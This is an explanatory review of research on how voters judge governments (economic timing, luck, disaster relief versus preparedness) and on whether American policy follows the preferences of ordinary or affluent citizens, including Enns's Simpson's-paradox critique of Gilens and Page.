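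The timing of economic growth can affect elections even if nobody plans it. Bartels found that average incomes grew faster under Democratic presidents, but mainly in the second year of the term, and that growth had slowed by the election. Under Republicans, growth peaked in the election year. Even for fairly poor families, at the 20th percentile of income, incomes grew 1.8 per cent in election years under Republicans and 1.0 per cent under Democrats. Voters who judged only by that year would have credited Republicans, even though most of them had done better under Democrats. Bartels thinks this helped Republicans win, though he says it is impossible to tell whether the pattern came from strategy or coincidence.

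Bartels notes that Douglas Hibbs used a similar model but found that voters discounted earlier years only modestly. Looking back on the research, Achen judges that it strongly supports a one-year memory, with occasional evidence that voters give a little weight to the year before that. Fourteen elections are too few to determine the exact weights, but the results are hard to reconcile with voters counting every year equally.

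### Luck and party loyalty

Wolfers (2002) found in *Are Voters Rational?* that voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect governors when the world price of oil rose and dismiss them when it fell, although governors have no influence on that price. Voters in states whose economies swing more sharply than the nation's likewise tended to re-elect governors in national booms and dismiss them in recessions. Voters showed some discernment by comparing their own state's economy with the country's. Wolfers called them "quasi-rational", meaning that they correct for luck by a rule of thumb that often goes wrong.

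The economist Andrew Leigh found something similar across countries in *Does the World Economy Swing National Elections?* (2009), which covered 268 democratic elections between 1978 and 1999. He divided each country's growth into world growth, which is luck for a national leader, and growth relative to the world, which is closer to competence. Both helped incumbents, but world growth helped more, so a world boom or slump could affect the vote more than how well a government managed the economy. In their chapter *Retrospective Accountability*, Achen and Bartels also cite a study in which Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco could predict the fortunes of Latin American leaders from commodity prices and American interest rates.

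Some evidence suggests that voters take into account what a government can affect. Ebeid and Rodden (2006), in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, found that the link between a state's economy and its vote for governor was weak where farming and natural resources dominated, and strong elsewhere. We would expect this if voters know that a governor can't set the price of wheat. It doesn't necessarily contradict Wolfers, since voters may discount such an economy in ordinary years but still reward the governor when oil prices jump.

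Party loyalty also distorts judgement. Bartels found in a 1988 survey that more than half of strong Democrats thought inflation had got worse during Ronald Reagan's eight years as president, although it had fallen from 13.5 per cent to about 4 per cent. Adam Brown, in *Are Governors Responsible for the State Economy?*, used four surveys to test whether voters divide blame between governor and president according to what each office does, and found that they preferred to blame whichever of the two belonged to the opposing party. People who judge like this are unlikely to change their vote whatever the government's record, so fewer voters are left to reward a good one.

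### Experiments with paid voters

Election data don't rule out that voters are right to focus on a government's last year. Policies take time to work, so that year may be the best evidence of how well it governed. Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz designed experiments in 2012 that removed this possibility. According to *Average voter is unable to accurately assess politicians, new research shows* (2012), a press summary of their work, about 4,000 people played games in which they judged fictional politicians and had a financial incentive to judge well. Their only accurate information about the incumbent's performance was their own earnings, which rose and fell during the game.

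The researchers then varied three things that should have made no difference: when players learned of the election, whether they won or lost a lottery, and whether they saw campaign rhetoric that drew attention to how they felt at that moment.

Players who learned of the election late gave more weight to recent earnings, and certain rhetoric had the same effect. Players also tended to reward the incumbent after winning the lottery and punish the incumbent after losing it. These patterns persisted even when the researchers made clear that the incumbent had nothing to do with the lottery and that late earnings were no more informative than early ones.

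Unlike players in a game, real voters have newspapers, opposition parties and years of experience to draw on, but they also have much less reason than a paid player to get the answer right. Still, the experiments show that recency and irrelevant luck can bias people who have the right information in front of them, so better information alone may not fix the problem. More encouragingly, people seem to judge a record better when they know from the start that they will have to judge it, which suggests that some of the forgetting comes from not keeping track.

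### Relief and preparedness

Disasters allow a cleaner test than the economy because researchers can measure what a government did about them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal spending in American counties to the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes. They compared each county with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country in each year.

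Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

Yet preparedness was a much better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 per cent more on it over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. At average levels of spending and damage, an extra $6.7 million saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. The benefits continue in later cycles but shrink as flood defences wear out. Allowing for this and for interest, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

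These figures are rough. The margin of error on the 0.105 alone means that a dollar might have saved anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in a cycle, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The figures are also averages, and the next project would probably save less than the best ones already built.

Healy and Malhotra also looked into why voters ignored preparedness. One possible reason was that a project might outlast the president who paid for it, but projects that started and finished within one term earned no votes either. Very large projects did no better than small ones. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris.

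Policy changed as these rewards would suggest. Federal relief spending rose from 11 cents per dollar of damage in the three years before the 1988 election to 59 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding a firefighting programme that mostly concerned terrorism. Votes were probably not the only cause. Officials told Healy and Malhotra that criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims, which also pushed the government towards relief.

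The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that the public is more interested in preparedness than legislators assume. This may be partly right, and it is compatible with the election results, because people can favour flood defences in a survey and still not notice four years later whether anyone built them.

### Credit for relief and blame for damage

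Campaign staff seem to expect disasters to cost votes. In 1992, as Achen and Bartels recount, a Republican official said "it wouldn't be so bad" if Hurricane Andrew left Florida for states where President George H. W. Bush had less chance of winning. In *Make it Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters did punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage. But the response to the disaster mattered much more. Both gained votes when the president declared a disaster, which releases federal aid. When a governor asked for aid and the president refused, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

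Presidents don't refuse aid at random, so some of this effect may reflect the kinds of disaster for which they refuse it. Blind anger is still a poor explanation for the split between the two offices, because it would hurt the governor as well. These voters knew that the governor had asked for help and the president had refused it.

Politicians respond too, but they do not always direct relief according to need. Healy and Malhotra found that counties received about 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. Andrew Reeves found that, after allowing for the damage, closely contested states received twice as many disaster declarations as other states.

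The Mississippi flood of 1927 seems to point the other way. It covered 26,000 square miles and forced more than 750,000 people from their homes. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, ran a relief operation that helped more than 120,000 families, and most observers thought the aid efficient and fair. He ran for president the next year and advertised this work in a campaign film, *Master of Emergencies*. *Disasters and Elections* (Heersink, Peterson and Jenkins, 2017) compares the change in the Republican vote between 1924 and 1928 in 98 flooded southern counties with the change in the rest of the South. By this measure, Hoover did 10.8 points worse in the flooded counties.

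Heersink and his co-authors checked this with a "synthetic control". They matched each flooded county to a weighted average of unflooded counties that had voted the same way from 1896 to 1924, and used it to estimate how the county would have voted without the flood. Hoover won 25.2 per cent of the vote in the flooded counties, compared with an estimated 45 per cent had there been no flood.

The size of this loss is suspicious. Hoover lost about 13 points in counties where the flood affected no more than 5 per cent of people, yet the first method found no clear loss where it affected at least half. Generous relief may have won back the worst-hit places, but a flood that reached so few people elsewhere is unlikely to have lost him 13 points there. The 1928 election was also unusual because Hoover's opponent, Al Smith, was a Catholic, and because many southern whites feared that Hoover would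 weaken segregation, especially where they were a minority. The flooded counties had a larger black population than the others (45 per cent against 27) and fewer Protestants. Heersink and his co-authors allowed for both differences and still found a large loss, but earlier elections can't show how those counties would have reacted to a contest like this one. The flood probably didn't help Hoover, but how much it hurt him is uncertain.

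### Why the disaster studies disagree

Rubin (2020), in *The political dynamics of voter retrospection and disaster responses*, reviewed thirteen studies and classed seven as finding that governments gained votes after disasters and six as finding that they lost votes. Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Heersink, Peterson and Jenkins estimated the combined effect of damage and relief, because the two went together so closely in the 1927 Mississippi flood. Researchers who separate them tend to find that governments lose votes for damage and gain votes for relief. Choi, Noy and Sedai (2025), in *Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences*, separated them for American counties from 1996 to 2020. The president's party lost votes after severe disasters, and federal disaster declarations won back a substantial part of the loss. Turnout also fell moderately, but the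 party lost votes mainly because voters switched to the opposition.

Timing also affects how voters respond to disasters. Rubin, citing work by Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller, reports that Germany's government gained about 7 points in the affected areas after it launched a very large relief programme for the 2002 Elbe flood. The gain fell to 2 points by 2005 and had disappeared by 2009. In *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, a study of American mayors from 1989 to 2021, Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025) found that a disaster in the same quarter as the election raised the incumbent's vote by more than 6 points, while earlier disasters made no difference. He explains this as people rallying round a leader in a crisis, an effect that soon fades. That is a large effect for such a brief mood, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

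In Colombia, by contrast, the president's side lost votes after disasters, especially when there were many of them and when they came within a year of the election. *Weathering the Ballot Box* reports this pattern from data on more than 47,000 climate-related disasters between 1998 and 2021. Relief reduced the loss only when disasters were few and close to election day. The two findings may be compatible, because a mayor is nearby after a storm and a president is far away, and because a government that can manage one flood may not be able to manage ten. India looks more like Colombia. Rubin cites a study of 28 Indian states in which relief won back only a fraction of the votes lost to extreme rainfall.

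Voters' party loyalties also affect how they react to disasters. Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Disasters, 'Partisan Retrospection,' and U.S. Presidential Elections*, examined Hurricane Sandy, which struck days before the 2012 election, too late for much federal aid to arrive. Damage reduced Barack Obama's vote in counties that had opposed him in 2008, but not in those that had strongly supported him, where it may even have helped him. They found a similar split in elections from 1972 to 2004. An average over all counties would hide this split, and would show a gain or a loss depending on which party's counties the storm hit.

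Nearly all this research also compares places hit by disaster with places that were not, so it would miss any votes that a president wins equally everywhere by handing out blankets on television.

### Can it be reasonable to punish a government for a disaster?

A flood can show voters things they couldn't see in dry weather, such as whether anyone maintained the levees. In *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018), Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg show that an event outside a politician's control can change election results even when every voter is fully rational, because it changes what voters can learn.

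Suppose voters think the incumbent has a 65 per cent chance of being competent and a newcomer has a 50 per cent chance. Without a flood, they keep the incumbent. Suppose also that competent governments limit flood damage 80 per cent of the time and incompetent ones 40 per cent. If a flood comes, there is a 66 per cent chance that damage is limited, and voters then raise their estimate of the incumbent's chance of being competent to 79 per cent. But there is a 34 per cent chance of heavy damage, after which the estimate falls to 38 per cent and voters choose the newcomer. So the flood gives a popular incumbent about a one in three chance of losing office, even though nobody blames the government for the rain.

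An incumbent whom voters give a 40 per cent chance of being competent would certainly lose without a flood. If a flood comes, there is a 56 per cent chance that the damage is limited, which would raise voters' estimate to 57 per cent and get the incumbent re-elected. If voters are rational, disasters therefore hurt favourites' chances and help underdogs. Since most incumbents who stand again are favourites, disasters should on average make incumbents more likely to lose.

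This is a good reply to the claim that every vote lost to a flood proves voters foolish, but it explains the size of the losses less well. In the example, floods don't lower voters' opinion of incumbents on average, because good and bad news balance out. Average vote shares can still fall a little, since a popular incumbent has more supporters to lose than to gain, but a 10-point loss would be hard to explain this way.

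It also predicts that voters will credit governments that prepared well once a disaster has tested them. Healy and Malhotra tested whether past preparedness spending mattered more to voters where damage was heavier, and their estimate of this effect was close to zero. This isn't decisive, because spending is a crude measure of readiness and the money may have been spent under a different president. But if voters do use disasters to learn who prepared, there is little sign of it in these elections.

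The argument also doesn't cover oil prices or the lottery in the experiments. Voters might learn a little about a governor from a boom in the world oil market, such as how sensibly the state spends the windfall, but a high oil price isn't itself a reason to keep the governor. Achen and Bartels would add that whether voters are rational matters little to democratic theory, because even voters who do their best with noisy information have only weak control. Still, when that weak control comes from sensible learning, it at least pushes governments in the right direction.

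### Can better-informed voters be worse off?

*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) uses a series of models to show that when voters know more or reason better, the government's performance sometimes improves and sometimes gets worse, because politicians adapt to how voters judge them. This challenges the common assumption among researchers that such voters would get better government.

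The earlier example can be extended to show one way this can happen. In it, an official governs well because a good record raises the chance of re-election from 40 to 60 per cent. If voters then learn from a reliable source that the official is very able, the chance might become 92 per cent after a good record and 90 per cent after a bad one, so the official stops trying. Voters can now select officials better but have lost their means of sanctioning them, and may be better or worse off overall.

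Blaming a government without asking whether it was at fault can also be useful. If voters punish a government for all flood damage, including damage it could not have prevented, they are being unfair, but they give it a reason to build levees that it would lack if they excused every flood. In the same way, a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to prevent accidents. The incentive works only for harm that a government can reduce, so it does nothing about shark attacks. It was also weak in Healy and Malhotra's data, where damage had no clear effect on the president's vote after they controlled for relief.

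So voters' bad judgement doesn't necessarily lead to bad government, and a better-informed electorate might not always get more from its politicians. Disaster preparedness, however, looks like a case where it would. Presidents already send relief where it wins votes, and they would have a reason to build more flood defences if voters noticed those as readily as they notice relief cheques.

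## Does policy ignore what ordinary citizens want?

Voters who are poor judges of a government's record may still get the policies they want, because officials who hope to stay in office can read opinion polls and act on them. The best-known research on this concludes that American officials respond mainly to the well-off. The political scientist Martin Gilens published it in 2005, in a 2012 book, and again with Benjamin Page in 2014. Enns (2026) counts more than 8,250 academic works that cite this research and argues, in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, that its most famous finding comes from how Gilens selected his data.

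### Support for 1,779 proposals

Gilens gathered national surveys that asked people whether they favoured a particular change in government policy, such as a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. He found 1,779 such proposals from 1981 to 2002. For each one he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, here called the poor, the middle and the affluent. A typical survey has about 1,000 respondents, too few to study a single percentile directly, so he fitted a curve relating support to income and read the three figures from it. He then checked whether each change happened within four years.

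Only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes, or 33 per cent, were adopted. Popular changes did better, but even they happened only about half the time. When at least 80 per cent of middle-income people favoured a change, it happened 47 per cent of the time, and with that much support from the affluent it happened 52 per cent of the time. When neither group favoured a change, it still happened 23 per cent of the time. Some failures are unavoidable because governments have limited money and legislative time, and a change that took five years is counted as a failure here. Still, this bias towards the status quo, which Gilens's critics accept exists, limits what any group of voters can get from a government.

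Gilens measured responsiveness by estimating how steeply a proposal's chance of adoption rises with a group's support for it. A slope of zero means that support makes no difference. Across all 1,779 proposals, the slope was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. We can't tell from these slopes which group officials were listening to, because the groups mostly wanted the same things. The correlation with affluent support was 0.84 for the poor and 0.94 for the middle, where 1 would mean that support in the two groups rose and fell exactly together.

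Gilens therefore kept only the proposals with a preference gap of more than 10 points. On the 723 proposals where the poor and the affluent differed by that much, the slope was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. By these estimates, the chance of adoption rises from about 20 to 47 per cent when support among the affluent rises from 20 to 80 per cent, but only from 34 to 35 per cent when support among the poor rises by the same amount. On the 322 proposals where middle-income and affluent preferences differed, the slope was −0.01 for the middle and 0.47 for the affluent. Gilens concluded that the median voter's wishes made no difference to what the government did.

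### Gilens and Page's test

In 2014 Gilens and Page reanalysed all the proposals, this time putting several possible influences into one equation to see which mattered after accounting for the others. They used the preferences of middle-income people to represent average citizens and those of the affluent to represent economic elites, and added the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. Taken separately, each predicted what government did, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for elites and 0.59 for interest groups. Taken together, the coefficients for elites and interest groups fell only slightly, to 0.76 and 0.56, while the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Journalists called the result oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not.

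The word "independent" matters in that sentence. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015), Gilens stresses that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because the affluent want them too. He claims that ordinary citizens benefit from these policies without causing them. If he is right, policy often matches their preferences even though they don't control it.

The equation also accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in which proposals passed.

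### Bashir's simulation and his simpler count

In 2015 the political scientist Omar Bashir tested whether Gilens and Page's method could miss real influence. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a coefficient of 0.41, about half that of elites, and ran the method on it. In more than 20 per cent of the runs, average citizens appeared to have essentially no influence.

Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir's simulation was flawed. Bashir had meant to build in an estimate of 0.41 for ordinary citizens, but turning a continuous outcome into a yes or no cut the average to 0.30. He then kept only the artificial datasets that resembled the real one in certain ways, about 5 per cent of the roughly 50,000 he generated, and in those the average was 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, the method wrongly found no influence in less than 1 per cent of cases. Gilens's argument is stronger,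 because a high correlation between two groups' opinions makes estimates less precise but doesn't by itself push one group's estimate towards zero.

Bashir's simpler count is stronger evidence against the popular version of the story. Most middle-income citizens and most affluent citizens were on opposite sides in 185 cases. The middle-income side got its way in 47 per cent of them, so, contrary to Gilens and Page's claim, it did not "generally lose". Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that each side won about half the time, according to the notes to an episode of the podcast Strength In Numbers.

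This count is weak evidence about influence, though. Two thirds of all proposals fail, which favours whichever side opposes change, and Bashir notes that the middle was more often that side. If it opposed the change in 60 per cent of these disputes, a government that ignored both groups and adopted a third of proposals at random would have given the middle its way 53 per cent of the time (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3). A figure of 47 per cent is therefore compatible with some tilt towards the affluent.

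### Getting your way by coincidence

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns suggested that middle-income voters have little reason to vote out officials who ignore them, because they may be getting coincidental representation, in which officials follow another group that wants the same things. Gilens had accepted that this happens when two groups agree, but he thought it could not happen when their preferences differed.

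Enns showed that policy doesn't ignore what ordinary citizens want. Suppose 52 per cent of middle-income people want a higher minimum wage and 72 per cent want more money for schools, while among the affluent the figures are 40 and 60 per cent. The groups differ by 12 points on each proposal, but both put schools first, so officials with room for one new law would spend more on schools whichever group they listened to. The real data look much like this, with a correlation of 0.68 between middle-income and affluent support even on proposals where there was a gap.

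He then estimated what would have happened if the middle had had the influence that Gilens attributed to the affluent, and the affluent had had none. About two thirds of the predicted chances of adoption fell within the margin of error of the predictions for the affluent. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans had a preference gap on 72 per cent of proposals, compared with 18 per cent for the middle and the affluent, and when he repeated the exercise for them, three quarters of the predictions fell outside the margin. Whether officials listened to Democrats or Republicans probably mattered more for policy in those years than which income group they listened to.

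Gilens answered that policy does not match middle-class wishes often enough to keep the middle class content. He found that when the strong preferences of the middle class and the affluent diverged, the affluent were twice as likely to get a change they strongly favoured. Enns pointed out in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison covered about 5 per cent of the proposals. Treating the two groups alike would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

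Twenty laws may be a small share of the total and still matter a great deal if they include ones like the minimum wage. Getting one's way by coincidence also lasts only as long as the two groups agree. And the surveys cover only proposals that someone thought worth asking about, so if the affluent can keep a proposal off the agenda altogether, it never enters the data. Enns grants that Gilens's data cannot be used to test whether this happens.

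### How pooling can hide influence

By 2026 Enns had a more basic objection. He argued that studying only the proposals with a preference gap can make a group look powerless when it isn't, because of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

Suppose a proposal's chance of adoption is 0.1, plus 0.5 times the share of the poor who support it, plus 0.3 if the rich favour it more than the poor do. Suppose also that there are four proposals, each with a 30-point gap in support between rich and poor.

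| Proposal | Who favours it more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The rich | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| B | The rich | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| C | The poor | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| D | The poor | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Support among the poor helps in both pairs. B has 30 points more of it than A, and its chance of adoption is 15 points higher. The same is true of D compared with C. But when all four proposals are taken together, the poor seem to have no influence at all. The chance of adoption averages 50 per cent whether 20 per cent of the poor support a proposal (A), half do (65 for B and 35 for C) or 80 per cent do (D). The same four chances rise steadily from 35 to 65 per cent as support among the rich increases.

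The line is flat because the proposals the poor like best don't get the bonus. Selecting proposals with a preference gap builds this pattern into real data. A proposal that the poor favour over the affluent by more than 10 points must have more than 10 per cent support among the poor, and one that the affluent favour by that margin must have less than 90 per cent support among the poor. So the proposals the affluent prefer cluster at the low end of the poor's support, and the proposals the poor prefer cluster at the high end. In Gilens's data, the affluent also favoured more of the proposed changes than the poor did, and the changes they favoured more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support.

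### What Enns found

Enns first reproduced Gilens's results exactly. He then added a separate intercept to the equation, which gives proposals preferred by the affluent their own baseline chance of adoption. This intercept is the bonus in the example. With it, the slope for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the slope for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

He also tried matching, which discards proposals until those the affluent prefer and those they like less have the same spread of support. This removes the lopsidedness without adding anything to the equation. Both fixes also changed a finding by Nolan Kopkin and Andrew Roberts (2023), who had concluded from Gilens's data that women's opinions had almost no bearing on policy. The table gives the slopes, including those from Enns's online supplement.

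| Group | Gap proposals only | With a separate intercept | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (compared with affluent) | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Affluent (compared with poor) | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Middle (compared with affluent) | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Affluent (compared with middle) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Women (compared with men) | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Men (compared with women) | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

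The estimate of 0.25 for the middle is not statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker for the group that matters most in theories of democracy than for the poor. The middle's estimate of 0.66 after matching comes from only 166 proposals. But the result for women is a good reason to distrust the old method. Women are more than half the population and vote more often than men, so it would be strange if politicians had ignored them for two decades. The method also finds no clear response to independents or Democrats.

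Enns then generated 1,000 artificial datasets that resembled Gilens's, in which support among the poor and among the affluent had the same effect on adoption, a slope of 0.164 each. When he kept only the proposals with a gap between the two groups' support, the typical slope was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had reported.

Enns's artificial data had equal slopes, but they also had a bonus for proposals that the affluent preferred, which he included because the real data have one. In the worked example, the flat line depends on that bonus. Suppose instead that the chance of adoption were 0.1 plus 0.25 times the support of each group, with no bonus. The combined line would then rise from 27.5 to 42.5 per cent for both the poor and the rich. So a government that treated both groups the same in every respect would not produce Gilens's result in this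 example. His flat line suggests that something favoured the proposals the affluent preferred, but it doesn't show that the poor have no influence.

### Whom does policy follow?

The corrected figures don't show that policy responds to what the poor want either. The four chances of adoption in the table of proposals A to D also fit a much simpler rule, 0.25 plus 0.5 times support among the rich, under which officials ignore the poor. Yet a researcher who added a separate intercept would still find that support among the poor raised the chance of adoption, because support among the poor rises and falls with support among the rich within each pair.

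Enns demonstrated the same problem with artificial data. When he let only the affluent influence policy, the corrected method still gave the poor a slope of about 0.31, and it gave the affluent about the same slope when he let only the poor influence policy. He concludes that Gilens's data cannot show which income group policy follows, because the groups' opinions are too alike even on issues where they differ. The data therefore don't establish whether officials ignore poor and middle-income citizens or listen to them.

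Gilens and Page's 2014 equation doesn't settle whether policy ignores ordinary citizens, because its result depends on a correction for measurement error. Before the correction, it implied that support from average citizens made a policy less likely to pass (−0.93) and that support from the affluent had a very large effect (1.66). Gilens and Page called these figures implausible and attributed them to shared error, which arises when a loaded question or a story in that week's news shifts every group's answers in the same direction. Using 161 sets of similar questions asked within the same year, Gilens estimated that this error made up 17 per cent of the covariance between middle-income and affluent answers, a measure of how far they moved together. Removing that share produced the published 0.03 for average citizens and 0.76 for the affluent.

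Enns argues that 17 per cent must be too high an estimate of error, because it counts every difference between answers to similar questions as error. In one pair, the first question was about making violations of privacy a crime and the second was about penalties that could put companies out of business. Support for the harsher penalty was 16 points lower among the poor, 15 lower among the middle and 13 lower among the affluent. These gaps may reflect real differences in how people viewed the two penalties.

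He reran Gilens's version of the analysis with 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections. In 12 per cent of them, the poor or the middle had a clear positive influence. In 56 per cent, either that happened or at least one group had a clear negative influence, a result Gilens himself considers implausible. So the method is unstable, although it rarely shows that the poor or the middle are influential. When Enns corrected Gilens and Page's equation only for random error, using Gilens's own estimates, the roles reversed, with a coefficient of 0.98 for the middle and −0.18 for the affluent.

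Studies that use other data often find smaller differences between income groups. Enns cites Bartels, who found unequal responsiveness in the American Senate but could not rule out equal responsiveness in the House of Representatives. Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson repeated the Senate analysis with much larger samples and did not find the inequality. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They did not find that lower income meant less representation. Their design has an advantage over Gilens's because it uses votes on actual proposals instead of survey estimates of opinion. However, it covers only one state, and voters may find it easier to influence a state legislator than Congress.

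Neither Gilens nor Page seems to have published a reply to the 2026 paper so far.

### Do the affluent still have an advantage?

Enns estimates that a proposal supported by half of the poor has a 45 per cent chance of adoption if the affluent like it more than the poor do, and a 20 per cent chance if they like it less. Enns doubts that this gap is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986 only 17 per cent of the affluent wanted to cut Medicare by $700 million, but even fewer of the poor did (6 per cent), so the cut counts as a proposal the affluent liked more and is given a higher chance of adoption. The affluent do not benefit when a cut that five in six of them oppose is more likely to pass.

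That is a fair point about the affluent, but the same examples look worse for the poor. Ending the "marriage penalty", which makes some couples pay more tax because they are married, had the support of 81 per cent of the affluent and 52 per cent of the poor. Help for students who couldn't afford college had the support of 81 per cent of the affluent and 94 per cent of the poor. Enns's estimates imply that the tax change had about a 50 per cent chance of being adopted, and the help with college about 33 per cent. In cases like these, the bonus works against the policies that the poor favour more than the affluent do.

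The bonus seems most likely to come from interest groups, very rich donors or politicians' own beliefs pushing in the same direction as the affluent, without the affluent having any say. Nobody has yet shown which of these forces matters most. Officials probably aren't obeying the affluent, because then the opinions of the poor would make no difference between two proposals with equal support among the affluent. Instead, the one the poor liked less was more likely to pass. Enns thinks it absurd that officials would track the difference between two groups' opinions and reward proposals for it. He prefers Erikson's explanation that proposals the poor care about face a harder political environment.

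Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”*, accepts the statistical point but questions how much it changes the political conclusion. Proposals still do better when the affluent like them more than the poor do, which sounds to him close to what people had already taken from Gilens. He also thinks most readers understood headlines such as "Politicians listen to rich people, not you" as claims about relative influence. Enns replied that many people took the headlines literally, and that the difference matters because a public with no influence at all would have no reason to take part in politics.

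Both are right about part of this. Unequal influence remains quite possible, and Enns's results are not evidence against it. But Gilens wrote that Americans at the 70th percentile of income appeared as powerless as poorer ones when they disagreed with the affluent. Taken literally, that claim would bring an elected government closest to a ruler who can ignore most of the population, and it no longer has evidence to support it.

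### The very rich

Even a perfect analysis of these data could not measure the influence of billionaires. In 2022 a household at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Page and Gilens suspected that a tiny group of the truly wealthy held much of the influence they had detected, but ordinary surveys reach almost none of these people.

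In a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area, with a median fortune of $7.5 million, Enns found a correlation of 0.67 between their opinions and those of the general public across 66 policy questions, compared with 0.94 between the middle and the affluent in Gilens's data. The affluent are therefore a poor proxy for the very rich, and Gilens's figures for them don't show how much the very rich get their way. Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a good deal between the 90th percentile and the top. That is plausible, but it needs direct evidence, such as studies of donations and how legislators respond to them.

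### The public against business groups

Since the data cannot separate one income group from another, Enns compared the public as a whole with organised interests. This comparison is easier because the public's opinions are almost unrelated to the positions of interest groups, with correlations of 0.13 for mass-based groups, such as trade unions and the National Rifle Association, and −0.07 for business groups. He rescaled each influence to run from 0, the lowest value in the data, to 1, the highest.

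The coefficient was 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups. Moving from the least to the most popular proposal multiplied the odds of adoption by about 22, and moving from the strongest business opposition to the strongest business support multiplied them by about 11. The difference between the public and business could be due to chance. When Enns allowed for random measurement error, the public's coefficient was 2.73, nearly double the 1.41 for business.

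These estimates make it hard to argue that American policy ignores public opinion, but they have limits. Enns doesn't claim to know that this is the true model, and 43 prominent groups are only part of the lobbying in Washington. The public here also includes the affluent, so a government that listened only to them would still appear to respond to the public as a whole. The comparison shows only that popular changes passed more often than unpopular ones, which could also happen if politicians had first persuaded the public to want them.

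## Does policy move when public opinion moves, or does opinion follow politicians?

The surveys behind the dispute over income groups treat each proposal as a separate case, so they help little in working out what happens when the public changes its mind. Other researchers follow opinion and policy over years or decades. If policy tends to move after opinion does, voters may be steering the government. But politicians also try to change opinion, and if voters get their views from politicians, they aren't steering it.

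### The public mood and national laws

In *The Macro Polity* (2002), Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson studied the United States from 1956 to 1996. They combined answers to many survey questions about what government should do into one index of public "mood", which runs from conservative to liberal. They measured policy broadly too, largely by tallying important liberal and conservative laws. According to Gilens's *Affluence and Influence* (2012), they found "nearly a one-to-one translation of preferences into policy" even after allowing for the effect of policy on opinion.

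That is a strong link, but a mood index and a tally of laws aren't measured in the same units, so the result is evidence that policy responds to changes in opinion, not that it matches what the public wants. It also comes from one country over about forty years, and two series that drift slowly can line up by chance.

Policy can follow the public mood because elections bring in different people, or because officials already in office read the mood and adjust before voters punish them. In a 1995 article, the same three researchers found signs of both. The House of Representatives seemed to respond mainly by adjusting, and the Senate mainly through turnover.

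A public with thin opinions might still guide politicians. Erikson (2012), in *Public Opinion at the Macro Level*, argues that American politics is more rational and predictable in the aggregate than individual voters' opinions would suggest. Suppose that 800 people out of 1,000 answer a question about welfare by tossing a coin, and only 200 have thought about it. If support among those 200 rises from 40 to 60 per cent, total support rises from 48 to 52 per cent, and the whole change comes from people who have thought about the question. Achen and Bartels object that the other people's errors cancel out only if they are independent. A misleading news story can push most of them in the same direction, and then the average is wrong too.

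### The thermostat

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. Few people could name the defence budget they want, but many can tell whether they want more than they have now. In his model,

demand for more spending = preferred spending − actual spending.

If people want defence spending of 60 and the government spends 50, the gap is 10. Raising spending to 57 cuts the gap to 3, even though nobody has changed their mind about the right level. Stuart Soroka, who works with Wlezien, gives a real example in the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*. Americans wanted much more defence spending in 1980, Ronald Reagan provided it, and demand for further increases fell over the next several years.

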